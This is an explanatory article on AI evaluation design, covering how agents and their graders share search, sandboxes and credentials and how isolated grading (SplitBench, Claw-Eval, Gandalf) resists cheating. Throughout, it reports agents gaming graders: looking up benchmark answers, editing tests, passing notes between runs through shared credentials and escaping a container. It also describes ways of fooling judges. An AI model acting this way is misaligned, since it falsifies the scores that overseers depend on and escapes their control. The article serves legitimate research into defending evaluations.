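# When AI Systems Under Test and Their Graders Share Search and Tools

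## How a system and its grader come to share search and tools

In an AI evaluation, a program gives an AI system a set of tasks and a grader scores the system's output. Researchers use these scores to track progress and companies use them to choose models, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues note in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026). In early evaluations of language models, the grader mostly scored one reply to one question. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The grader often has tools too, sometimes the same ones. If both use the same search engine, the agent might find the expected answer, or the grader might find the same wrong page that misled the agent.

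### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The system under test is the model or agent that attempts the task, together with its tools. It usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The harness is the software that runs the tasks, connects the tools and calls the grader. Each attempt produces a transcript (the full record of outputs and tool calls) and an outcome (the state of the environment at the end). The two can differ. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The grader examines the transcript, the outcome or both, and assigns the score.

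The simplest grader checks whether the agent's answer exactly matches a reference answer written by the benchmark's makers. This check is fast and repeatable, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the format is unexpected.

Evaluators grade code with software tests. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from Python projects and accepts a repair only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. Such a grader has to run the agent's code. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, does so in the same container (a closed-off part of a computer) where the agent worked, and SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, reuses the agent's machine, according to Houlamy and colleagues.

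Research reports have no such tests, so evaluators turn to a judge, a grader that is a language model. It often works from a rubric, a list of written criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or unmet. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the ordinary judge as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the work, $C$ is the material that comes with it (the rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Apart from what it learned in training, such a judge has only $x$ and $C$ to go on. An agentic judge can look further before it decides:

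$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), \quad \hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

The state $s_0$ contains the work and the initial material. At each step, the judge's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, such as a search query or a command to open a file. A source $\Omega$, such as a search engine, file system or database, returns the result $o_t$, and the update $u$ adds it to the state. When the checking ends at step $T$, the function $g$ turns the final state into a verdict. The definition allows the judge to use the same $\Omega$ as the agent.

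### Why some graders need search or tools

You and colleagues describe two gaps that an ordinary judge cannot close. The first is the state of the environment, which the agent's text may not show. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, give the examples of an email that the agent should have sent and a spreadsheet whose formulas should carry a value from one tab to another. Converting the spreadsheet to plain text removes the formulas. The second gap is knowledge. A judge may have no reliable memory of a drug's current prescribing information, in which case it cannot tell whether a report gives the right dose.

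The second gap comes up constantly with research questions, partly because, as Anthropic warns, the ground truth for such tasks shifts as the reference content changes. Some benchmarks therefore have the judge search the web. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs the judge to check a report's key statements with retrieval tools, which find documents for a query, to mark each statement right, wrong or unknown, and to record the address of the evidence. In *DailyReport* (2026), the judge may not decide from its existing knowledge alone. If only one web page bears on a claim, the judge must accept that page's conclusion, even though the agent may have taken the claim from the same page.

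Tools seem to make judges more accurate. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 recorded agent runs with known outcomes, drawn from web search, data systems and graphical interfaces. The judges were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Judges that could search and inspect the environment beat those that couldn't by 0.13 on average, but still averaged only 0.72. The benchmark left out search tasks with fast-changing content such as prices, so the result is little evidence about those. You and colleagues compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks lean towards preferences between answers, where outside evidence probably matters less.

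### One question through six channels

In an invented benchmark task, an agent must find out what a city's tram line cost and why it went over budget. The benchmark has a reference answer for the cost, 412 million euros, taken from the city's final audit. It has none for the reasons, so an agentic judge must check those by search. According to the audit, the overrun came from relocating old water pipes, but a widely copied news story attributes it to a contractor's bankruptcy. The agent searches the web and writes a short report with citations, and the judge then checks the report through the same search service.

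This sharing can cause leaks and bias. In a leak, information from the grading side reaches the system. For example, the agent finds the benchmark's answer file and copies "412 million" without researching anything. In a bias, no answer leaks, but the grader inherits the system's errors or preferences. For example, the agent repeats the bankruptcy story, and the judge searches, finds the same story at the top of the results and marks the explanation correct. Blocking access to the answer file would stop the leak but not the bias. Giving the judge a different search engine might reduce the bias, but the agent could still find an answer file on the open web.

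The agent and the judge may share six things: the place that holds the answers, the search index and its cache, the sandbox, network services and their credentials, the retrieved evidence, and the model that ranks documents.

An agent's search may reach a public dataset that contains the test answers. *Background*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers this way. This is called search-time contamination, in which a system being tested retrieves clues or answers derived from the test set. CAISI also discovered that agents had found the solution to a security puzzle in a configuration file left within their reach.

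The search index is the service's catalogue of pages, and a cache keeps copies of earlier results to save time and money. Suppose the judge has graded one attempt at the tram question, and its queries and the pages it opened are now in a cache that later attempts also use. The cache could then reveal to the system being tested what the judge looks for. Gaps in the index can also do harm, because if the service never indexed the audit, neither the system nor the judge will find the passage about the water pipes, however well they search.

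When the judge has to rerun something in a shared sandbox, such as the agent's sum of the tram line's yearly costs, it depends on the files and programs that the agent left there. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the evaluation framework Inspect AI keeps its scorers outside the sandbox, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so inside the sandbox. Information can also flow from the scorer to the agent. In tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one model obtained an answer that the scorer had already computed.

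Network services are easy to overlook because they seem unrelated to answers. In OpenAI's internal security evaluations, agents were allowed to use a package mirror, a local source of software libraries. The agents used its shared credentials to build a message board where separate runs left notes for one another, as Houlamy and colleagues recount from OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Those notes passed only between systems under test, but if the tram judge logged in to such a service with the same account as the system it was grading, that system might be able to read the judge's files too.

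Sometimes the judge reads the pages that the agent collected instead of searching. Anthropic recommends a groundedness check, which tests whether the retrieved sources support the report's claims. The bankruptcy story would pass because the agent's sources support it. Anthropic pairs this check with others for coverage of key facts and the authority of the sources, which the tram report would need. Retrieved pages can also contain text that a judge mistakes for instructions. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues warned that a judge's access to search engines and other outside systems creates more openings for such attacks.

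The ranking model determines which documents come first. If it ranks short news items above long audits, both the system and the judge will get the news items first, even if the judge runs on a different language model and words its queries differently. Evaluators call an evaluation circular when it scores a system with a component that the system also uses to produce its output.

A system and its grader can share a model as well as search. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both solver and evaluator. The solver searches and writes reports. The evaluator chooses the criteria, can search the same evidence source and scores the reports, and it earns a reward when repeated reports on one question agree. Training used no answer key, and when Zhu and colleagues froze the solver, the evaluator learned to choose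 superficial criteria that produced agreement and discouraged citation. The full method did better, raising overall report scores by 2.5 to 5 points in all four set-ups on one benchmark. GPT-5.2 judged those reports, but it had also set limits on the evaluator's criteria during training, so it was not a fully independent judge.

### Cheating, contamination and gaming

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, defines terms for part of this subject. It defines evaluation cheating as a model's exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". The two categories of cheating are solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, a model gains access to information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming,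 a model exploits a flaw in the automated scoring and gets a high score without doing the intended task.

CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, not whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. Which behavior is acceptable therefore depends on the task. An agent answering the tram question is meant to find the city's audit, not the answer file.

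Solution contamination can come from any source that contains an answer, not only from a leak on the grading side. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read later versions of the code in which someone had already fixed the bug. On Cybench, a set of old hacking-competition puzzles, some models found walkthroughs that competitors or organisers had posted after the contest.

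In grader gaming, the system influences the grader, so the sandbox and the retrieved evidence are the obvious channels. Gaming doesn't always require a shared channel, though. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, models produced the effect that the scorer checked for without using the intended vulnerability. Access to the files used in grading isn't always enough either. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the test files, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores them before grading.

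| Shared channel | Solution contamination | Grader gaming | Bias without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place that holds the answers | The system reads the reference answer | The system changes the answer, if it can write there | None by itself |
| Search index and cache | A query returns the answer file or traces of earlier grading | The judge finds a page that the system planted | Both sides miss the same pages |
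| Sandbox | Leftover files reveal the solution | The system alters tests or programs that the grader uses | Both rely on the same faulty library |
| Network services and credentials | A download contains the solution, or notes pass between runs | The system reaches the grader through a common account | Both rely on the same outdated data source |
| Retrieved evidence | Evidence from earlier grading reaches the system | Selected pages or hidden instructions sway the judge | The judge sees only what misled the system |
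| Ranking model | Brings an indexed answer to the top | Text written to suit the ranker reaches the judge first | Both read the same top results |

The last column does not fit CAISI's definition well. An agent that believes the bankruptcy story gets a wrong score without having exploited anything in the ordinary sense. A search of its transcript for cheating would find an honest mistake.

This differs from the older problem of test data in a model's training set, where the model saw the questions or answers before the test and may recall them with every tool switched off. CAISI notes that contamination during the test can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so that training could not have included it. Fresh questions help against memorised answers but not against an answer file that goes online the same week.

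Evaluators disagree about how much sharing to permit. Houlamy and colleagues want a grader that relies on nothing the system can influence. They propose split verification, which runs the submitted work in one place and judges its outputs in another that holds the answers. Dücker and colleagues want the grader inside the system's own environment, with read-only access to the same files, libraries and tools. A third option is to keep a shared search path but control it. Evaluators can ban certain sites with a blocklist, permit only those on an allowlist, or replace the live web with a frozen collection, which is a fixed set of stored documents. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI commits to running coding evaluations offline and to allowing package installation and selected domains in security evaluations. It also recommends transcript review, which means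 searching the record of each run for signs that the system did not earn its score as intended. The dispute is partly about facts, namely how much answers found by search raise scores and whether graders favour systems that share their retrieval. The rest is about how much accuracy and realism would be lost through separation, and how much cheating it would fail to stop.

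## The case for a grader the system cannot reach

A score should reflect the system's work. If the system can change the place where the grader takes its measurements, a high score might mean good work or an altered measurement, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that a grader should take no measurement in a state that the system controls. Their argument holds even if agents rarely cheat, as long as evaluators can't rule out cheating from the result.

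People who want the grader out of the system's reach also make a practical argument that fixing graders one flaw at a time hasn't worked well. They cite BenchJack, an automated benchmark auditor that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. After one round of repairs, it still found working exploits in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. BenchJack's makers blamed design choices, such as letting the agent share an environment with the evaluator, and called for a redesign.

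### Privilege separation and programming contests

Houlamy and colleagues propose a redesign based on privilege separation, an old technique from computer security. It divides a system into parts and gives each part only the access it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one part doesn't get the rest. For example, a web server might handle strangers' requests in a process that cannot read the password file. In an evaluation, the agent needs the task and a workspace, the environment that runs its code needs the test inputs, and only the grader needs the answers.

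Organisers of programming contests met this problem long before there were coding agents. Their graders compile programs from contestants who may want to cheat, run them on test inputs and check the outputs. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) suggested designing a contest system as a secure IT system from the start. Mareš, who served on the technical committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), describes its grading in *Security of Grading Systems* (2021). From 2010, IOI contestants wrote functions that the organisers combined with a small piece of grading code into a single program, so a contestant's code could read and change the grader's memory.

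Mareš gives the example of a guessing game in which the grader picks a secret whole number between 0 and 1,000,000, and the contestant's program may ask up to 20 questions of the form "is it less than $x$?" Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a program that halves the range each time needs all 20, so the limit makes the task hard. But the grader keeps its count of questions in memory that the program can also reach. By restoring an earlier copy of that memory, the program can lower the count and ask more than 20 questions. Organisers tried obscure names, disguised input files and a secret string in the output, but still found some successful cheating. Mareš calls such measures security by obscurity and rejects them. He recommends checking correctness outside the sandbox after the program has stopped, with a narrow and well-defined interface between the trusted and untrusted parts.

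A separate grader can still run the work under conditions close to those in which it was produced. IOI 2025's *Grading Environment* describes grading servers identical to the contestants' machines, except that the organisers turn off a few processor features, so timings may differ slightly.

Mareš also warns that information can flow back through the results. If the grader reports the time and memory that a program used on each test, the program can use both to encode information about the secret input. It can use anything from 1 to 256 megabytes, which encodes 8 bits, and stretch its running time to one of 49 distinguishable values, which encodes 5 more. These 13 bits per test per submission can reveal the sizes of the inputs, but they aren't enough to copy the test data.

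### Good behaviour and architecture

Evaluators could instead train or instruct models not to cheat. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, call this an inner protection, a constraint on the agent's behaviour, as opposed to an outer protection, which evaluators build into the environment. Their position paper is about security benchmarks, which reward an agent for finding and exploiting weaknesses. They think it is a mistake to trust such an agent to leave the benchmark's own weaknesses alone, because cheating uses the same skill that the benchmark tests.

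Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an invented benchmark in which an agent looks for flaws in small programs inside a container. The answers are on the host machine, but the evaluators have left the container with access to the host's management interface. An agent that notices this can read every answer without analysing any of the programs. Abdelnabi and colleagues infer that the environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-vetted cryptographic library, escaping a container on an average Linux system may be easier than finding a flaw in the library.

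They ask for hardware-enforced isolation, separate privilege domains for the agent and the answers, and verification that the agent completed the task. They would also plant canaries in case these safeguards fail. Canaries are hidden random values that an honest solver has no reason to see, so if an agent reproduces one, its score doesn't count. They also suggest paying for an attack in advance. If an agent told to cheat can't compromise the environment on a budget of, say, $10,000, evaluators could treat the environment as effectively secure.

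Abdelnabi and colleagues say that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. This seems too strong, since the frameworks compared below all isolate the agent to some degree, though they mostly fail to isolate the grading. The concern also extends beyond security benchmarks. Houlamy and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, where some agents passed tests that contradict the task's specification and so can be passed only by cheating.

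### How SplitBench grades a task

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a framework for coding tasks. In their threat model, the attacker is the agent under test. It may know everything about the grading except the hidden test data and any randomness behind the test inputs. It can also act after it has finished working, through the code it leaves for the grader to run. They trust the isolation software, the benchmark's authors and SplitBench's own components, but not the environment in which the tests run, even though SplitBench creates it.

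They set four security goals:

- **Mutual isolation:** the agent and the grader run in separate environments, and the agent's work reaches the grader through one defined channel.
- **Verdict integrity:** only the grader decides whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment that runs the tests.
- **Test case isolation:** no test can affect another.
- **Access control:** the agent reaches only what a written policy allows.

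The running example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent has to add Python-style slice steps to ABS, a small scripting language. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should take every second character from the start and give `"ace"`.

The agent works in the agent environment, which contains the public instructions and the source code of the ABS interpreter. It can try expressions there as often as it likes, but those runs don't count. Its requests to the model provider go through a relay that adds the credentials, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. A proxy limits its other traffic to an allowlist.

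When the agent stops, SplitBench captures the candidate, meaning the files the agent changed in the directories meant for its work. For ABS, that means the interpreter's repository without its test files and build cache. The candidate excludes any system tool the agent replaced elsewhere and any process it left running. The environment that reads the agent's files has no network access and executes nothing from them. SplitBench checks this environment's output in case the files have compromised the environment.

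SplitBench then copies the candidate onto a fresh copy of the task's original environment and builds the interpreter. It runs the tests in cases, each of which is a single test or a group that the original benchmark runs together. The ABS task has 12 tests with 109 inputs, divided into four cases. Each case gets its own evaluation environment, which is a fresh copy of the built interpreter's environment. It has no network access, and SplitBench destroys it when the case ends.

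The Oracle, a trusted program outside all of these environments, keeps the expected values. It releases a challenge that contains `"abcdef"[::2]` but not `"ace"`. In the evaluation environment, a small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on the expression and returns the result, here the string `"ace"`. The adapter holds no expected values and does not judge the result. SplitBench checks that the reply has the declared format and size, and the Oracle compares it with the expected value. Another input in the same test is `"abcdef"[::0]`, which should produce an error message that the step cannot be 0.

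In symbols, let $q_i$ be the challenge for case $i$, $k_i$ the expected values, and $E_c$ an evaluation environment that the candidate $c$ may control completely. The environment returns an observation $o_i$, and the verdict is

$$o_i = E_c(q_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{judge}(o_i, k_i)$$

where the judge function returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a candidate has to pass every case. If the environment reported $\hat{y}$ itself, a candidate that controlled it could simply report 1. Here the candidate can fake $o_i$, but the fake has to match $k_i$ and the candidate has seen only $q_i$. Working out `"ace"` from `"abcdef"[::2]` is the task.

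This protection is weaker when the answers are easy to guess. If a test expects only an error or no error, the candidate may be able to give the right response without doing the work, and the Oracle can't detect this because it checks only the output.

Only the hidden data (the expected answers and unreleased test inputs) and a random seed have to stay secret. Whoever runs the evaluation picks a new seed each time, so when the original tests draw random inputs, an agent that has read the Oracle's code still can't predict them. SplitBench's own code, the adapters and the grading rules can all be public. This fits Mareš's objection to obscurity, and it is realistic because benchmark makers often publish their graders.

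SplitBench cannot stop an agent from remembering a test's expected values from training or finding them on a permitted site. Either could happen with the 180 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues converted from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, because both benchmarks have published their tests. The researchers put this risk outside their threat model and advise benchmark makers who need protection from it to keep their test inputs unpublished. By default, Houlamy and colleagues switch off the model provider's own web search, because its traffic never passes through SplitBench's proxy.

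SplitBench doesn't follow its own principle everywhere. DeepSWE tasks often come with regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the Oracle accepts the results reported by the original test runner, which runs in an environment the candidate controls, so the candidate could forge them. Forged results alone wouldn't let it pass, because the Oracle still compares values for the new feature, but it might break an old feature and hide the damage.

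Split verification also depends on the isolation software. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker containers, and Houlamy and colleagues accept that such an exploit would defeat all its boundaries. But they don't think a stronger sandbox could replace split verification, because the known attacks on grading mostly used access that the benchmark had granted.

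### Six classes of weakness

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks into six classes. Their classes are narrower than CAISI's two categories of cheating and lead more directly to countermeasures.

| Class | What goes wrong | SplitBench's countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent obtains expected answers, hidden tests or acceptance conditions | Expected answers never enter an environment that the agent or its code can reach |
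| Forged observations | The grader accepts a report of success without checking it | The Oracle compares values and ignores claims of success |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they need | Only files from declared directories enter a fresh environment |
| Cross-case interference | Leftovers from one test change another or pass information to it | Each case has its own environment |
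| Malicious evidence | The output exploits the program that reads or judges it | Strict formats, and limits on size, time and memory |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent reaches places the task doesn't need, or misuses a permitted service | An allowlist and a relay, which help only partly |

A separate grader can still mishandle the evidence it receives. SplitBench reports that one of its own Oracles used a number from the candidate's reply to decide how much memory to reserve, so a malicious reply with a huge number could have used up the host machine's memory. This is probably a bigger problem when the grader is a language model. SplitBench can require a short reply in a fixed format, but a model judging a research report has to read free text, which may contain passages written to sway it.

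The principle needs some adapting for research tasks. In the tram example, a separate grader could compare the reported cost with the 412 million euros in the audit, as the Oracle does with `"ace"`. To check the reasons for the overrun, a judge would search from an environment that the agent can't reach, with its own account and cache, and treat the agent's pages as claims to verify. That would close off the answer file and the cache. It would not remove the bias towards the bankruptcy story, because the agent never controlled the news site.

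### What other frameworks leave to trust

Houlamy and colleagues compare SplitBench with seven existing arrangements, all of which run the agent's code to grade it. The table follows their account.

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What the verdict still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | Files, tools and processes that the agent left there |
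| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's patch | A test log that the patch can influence |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Separate user accounts within that container |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | The state in which the agent left it |
| Harbor, shared mode | The agent's container | The tests and tools in that container |
| Harbor, separate mode | A separate container with the agent's patch | Any files that the patch adds |
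| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The grading container, under a restricted account | File permissions, the task's image and the kernel |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each case | The isolation software and the Oracle's checks |

Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE both use the Harbor task framework, Terminal-Bench 2.0 in its shared mode and DeepSWE v1.1 in its separate mode. By Houlamy and colleagues' rating, only SplitBench prevents forged observations, cross-case interference and malicious evidence by design, and nothing fully prevents access-policy misuse. They designed SplitBench around the same six classes that the rating covers, so its good rating isn't surprising. Where each framework runs its tests is more useful to know than the rating. The SWE-bench harness, for instance, has a note in its code that a patch can print lines that look like passing tests. The harness catches these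 lines only when the test command also ends in an error.

Harbor's own pages support the description of both modes. In shared mode, according to the guide to Rewardkit, Harbor's package of grading tools, Harbor copies a task's tests into the container, runs them there and writes the score to a file. *Verify Harbor tasks in a separate sandbox* (Harbor, 2026) announced the separate mode in May. Task authors have to opt in and list the files to copy from the agent's sandbox to the grader's. Harbor calls this "an additional security boundary". That is accurate, but the boundary does not guarantee verdict integrity, because the copied files may include code that then runs next to the tests. According to Harbor's general documentation, task authors can also choose the user account under which the agent runs. They might use this to protect files in shared mode, much as METR does, so shared mode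 could be somewhat safer than the comparison implies.

Putting the grader in a separate container doesn't seem to be enough. Zeng and colleagues moved the grader into a separate container with a clean image and hardened it repeatedly, but their strongest attacker, which could read the grader's code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on their Terminal-Bench tasks. Houlamy and colleagues, who cite this result, point out that the grader still computed its verdict where the agent's code ran.

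The Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026, comes closest to SplitBench. A grader can use it to run submitted code under an account with few rights, so that the code doesn't report its own result. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. Its trust assumptions differ from SplitBench's. All the test cases share one container, which runs the submitted code and also holds the expected answers, protected only by file permissions. If the code gains control of that container, it can read the answers, whereas SplitBench's Oracle keeps them elsewhere. Each task's author also decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust. An author who relies on the submitted program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, can still accept a false success.

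Whether this difference matters depends on how likely agents are to break out of a restricted account. For a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks, the Worker may be enough, and it takes authors less work than a full split. It seems a poor choice for testing how well agents can break into systems.

### Lighter forms of separation

Some evaluations keep the grading material away from the agent without treating the whole test environment as hostile. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in time. The benchmark has 300 tasks in which agents operate services such as email and calendars, work with images and video, or question a simulated user. Each run starts in a fresh container that holds no reference answers or grading scripts. These enter the container only after the agent has stopped, and the harness then runs its checks there.

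An agent therefore can't read the answers from its container while it works. It can still leave changed files or tools behind, and the checks will run among them, so forged observations and tampering remain possible. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping two records outside the container: a trace of every tool call, and a log that each simulated service writes of the requests it receives. The score gives these records a lot of weight:

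$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha \, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta \, s_{\text{robustness}}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

If a tool call or a service log matches one of the task's forbidden actions, $s_{\text{safety}}$ becomes 0 and so does the whole score. An agent can't undo that by cleaning up its container.

Claw-Eval's agents have web search, and Ye and colleagues publish the tasks and graders, so an agent could still look them up in principle. Partly for this reason, Ye and colleagues keep a private set of extra tasks. In the 38 dialogue tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user and judges the conversation, and it is also one of the systems being compared. Ye and colleagues replaced it in those roles with models from other companies and reran three systems. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first, leading by 2.6 points with its own model family in those roles, 2.6 with GPT-5.4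 and 5.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results show no sign of self-preference, though three systems are a small sample.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by the CLE Team, lets evaluators run the agent and the grader on different machines, since the two communicate through a single interface. The exam tests whether agents improve with experience, using 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. Each run has its own credential, which makes it harder for one run to leave notes for another, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared account. Each grading request starts a new container, where an agentic judge checks the submitted files and a snapshot of the applications' data against a rubric that the agent never sees. The judge compares the work with outcomes that human experts wrote down in advance and doesn't solve the task itself, so it has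 less need to repeat the agent's searches.

The main gap in the grader's isolation is the feedback. In one of the two test settings, an agent that fails a level learns which category of the rubric it failed and may try once more. This is the kind of return channel that Mareš described, but it is narrow. If a rubric had eight categories, naming one would convey at most 3 bits. The CLE Team provides the feedback to see whether agents learn from criticism. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the feedback and the second attempt together raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning, from the hint itself, or from having another try. Malicious evidence is another gap, since the judge has to read files that the agent wrote.

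### Whether a remote grader sees too little

Critics of separation object that much of an agent's work, such as a running server, a changed database or a sent email, can't be captured in copied files. For this reason, Dücker and colleagues want the grader inside the agent's environment. A grader that receives only a few exported files might fail good work because the evidence wasn't exported, or pass bad work because the exported part looked fine.

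Proponents answer that a closer view of something the agent controls is not necessarily better evidence. A grader inside the sandbox might find a file saying that an email went out, but the agent could have written that file. In Claw-Eval, the simulated mail service records the request it received, along with its contents. The grader also gets the full trace, so it can see a forbidden step that left no mark on the final state, which a grader that only inspects the sandbox would miss.

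Ye and colleagues offer some support for this. Of the problems their full pipeline detected, a plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the failures to recover from errors. These figures exclude anything the pipeline itself missed. They also did not test the read-only grader that Dücker and colleagues propose.

Designs that keep the grader out of reach can also export more than a few files. The CLE Team takes a snapshot of the applications' data. SplitBench rebuilds the agent's work on a fresh copy of the original environment and runs it there. Its relay also keeps a trusted record of every request to the model, which people or automated monitors can review for signs of cheating. Houlamy and colleagues would not let such a review change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead a monitor.

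A separate grader still can't check some kinds of work. According to Harbor, its separate mode can't inspect running processes, and a task must write anything the grader needs to a listed file. SplitBench can't yet grade a task whose result is a running service, and it can't judge speed targets or most file permissions. The contests might offer a partial remedy. For interactive tasks, Mareš suggests leaving the contestant's program running and having a separate grader send it queries through a pipe, a simple channel between two processes. A grader could test an agent's server similarly by sending it requests from outside and comparing the replies with answers kept off the server. Mareš cautions that a pipe can be too slow for tasks with many exchanges, and that the faster alternatives need more study.

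## The case for grading inside the system's own environment

A grader outside the agent's environment can test how the agent's server responds by sending it requests, but it gets much less evidence about how a spreadsheet calculates or what happened in a mailbox. This is the main reason Dücker and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Handshake AI, want the grader inside the environment. If the evidence needed to judge a criterion is missing, a better model or a more careful prompt can't recover it.

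### What plain text and transcripts leave out

Suppose an agent values a company in a spreadsheet with separate tabs for the assumptions, forecast and valuation, and a criterion asks whether a change in the growth rate carries through to the valuation. A sound workbook links the tabs with formulas, while in a poor one the agent typed 102.1 into the last cell. Both show the same 102.1 in a screenshot or after conversion to text. A grader with the file can read the formula, or change the growth rate in a copy and see whether the valuation changes.

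Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, describe a similar case, a budget workbook that has to assign expenses to the right payers, total them and give revenue after tax. Their evaluator at first checked labels and column headers, which left all the arithmetic untested. A revised version read the expense and revenue cells, so it could recompute the totals. Removing active inspection from the method lowered the pass rate from 37.0% to 34.3% on 600 office-workflow tasks and from 49.5% to 46.0% on 97 banking-service tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the same language model did the work and checked it, and the pass rates measure the outputs it selected, not the accuracy of its verdicts.

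As with the flight booking described earlier, an agent asked to send an email may report success while the email sits in the drafts folder. A grader that can query the mail service can check the sent folder. But the final state won't show whether the agent looked up the recipient's address before sending, which only the transcript records.

Citations raise the same problem. A transcript may contain only the search snippet the agent read, such as "the tram line cost 412 million euros". If the next sentence on the page excludes vehicles from that figure, a judge that reads only the snippet will miss the exclusion. You et al. add that a judge without outside evidence may mark down a valid but unfamiliar method.

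### How rubrics led to three design principles

Dücker and colleagues examined grading criteria to work out what a grader needs. They used BankerToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that take a junior investment banker five hours on average. The agent gets a folder of documents, market data and company filings, and delivers spreadsheets, slides and reports. They sampled 24 tasks, whose rubrics contain 2,464 criteria.

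A language model labelled each criterion with the skills a grader would need to judge it. Software grouped similar labels into 80 clusters, and the model merged these into nine capabilities. The model then assigned each criterion up to three capabilities, with the most relevant first. The table shows how often each capability came first.

| What the grader has to do | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
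| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2% |
| Inspect fonts, colours, layout and branding | 16.5% |
| Compare a stated value with the brief or the source data | 16.2% |
| Confirm that the required sections, files and columns exist | 13.1% |
| Trace a value across tabs or files | 9.2% |
| Check labels, tab names and headers | 9.1% |
| Check disclosures, and whether the claims fit the analysis | 5.2% |
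| Check dates, periods and their order | 5.0% |
| Check accounting signs, identities and completeness | 4.6% |

The number of capabilities, nine, is not very informative because the researchers had told the model to produce between eight and ten. The share of criteria under each capability is more informative. Tracing a value across tabs or files is the strongest reason to open the original workbook, but it is the main capability for fewer than a tenth of the criteria. Other capabilities can also depend on the original file. Dücker and colleagues count six of the nine, by their own reading of the list, as needing structure or state that conversion to text destroys.

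They draw three principles from it. Reactive verification means the judge is an agent that decides which files to open and which tools to use for each criterion. They argue that a fixed procedure wouldn't work because two criteria of the same kind can need quite different checks. Environment alignment means the judge runs in the tested agent's environment and can read its final state. Domain guidance gives the judge conventions that the criteria leave unstated, such as which accounting entries should be negative. Experts write this guidance once for a whole benchmark, and it contains no answers to particular tasks.

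Environment alignment also saves evaluators from writing software to translate each kind of file for the judge, because the judge can use the tools that a new benchmark already provides for its agents.

### How Gandalf grades a finished run

Gandalf is the open-source grader that Dücker and colleagues built on these principles. It starts its judge only after the agent has finished. The judge runs on a temporary copy of the agent's working directory, under a separate user account with narrow permissions. It gets the task, the criteria without their weights, the agent's final message and any domain guidance. For the banking tasks, the researchers also put the full transcript in the copied directory.

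The judge has a terminal and a file editor, and can call the environment's own tools. To check the valuation, for instance, it can open the workbook with the spreadsheet library already installed in the environment, follow the formulas across tabs and run code to recalculate the result. For each criterion, it returns a verdict of met or unmet, with its reasoning and the evidence it checked. If some verdicts are missing, Gandalf retries only those criteria.

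Access is read-only because a judge with full access could change the thing it is grading. A judge looking into a missing email might send it by mistake and then find it in the sent folder. In the banking tests, the judge had 15 read-only tools, which returned data from a fixed snapshot. In a second set of tests, on personal-assistant tasks called OpenClaw, the researchers removed every action that would change a message, a booking or a calendar. Read-only access also lets a second judge examine the same evidence, which helps when someone disputes a verdict.

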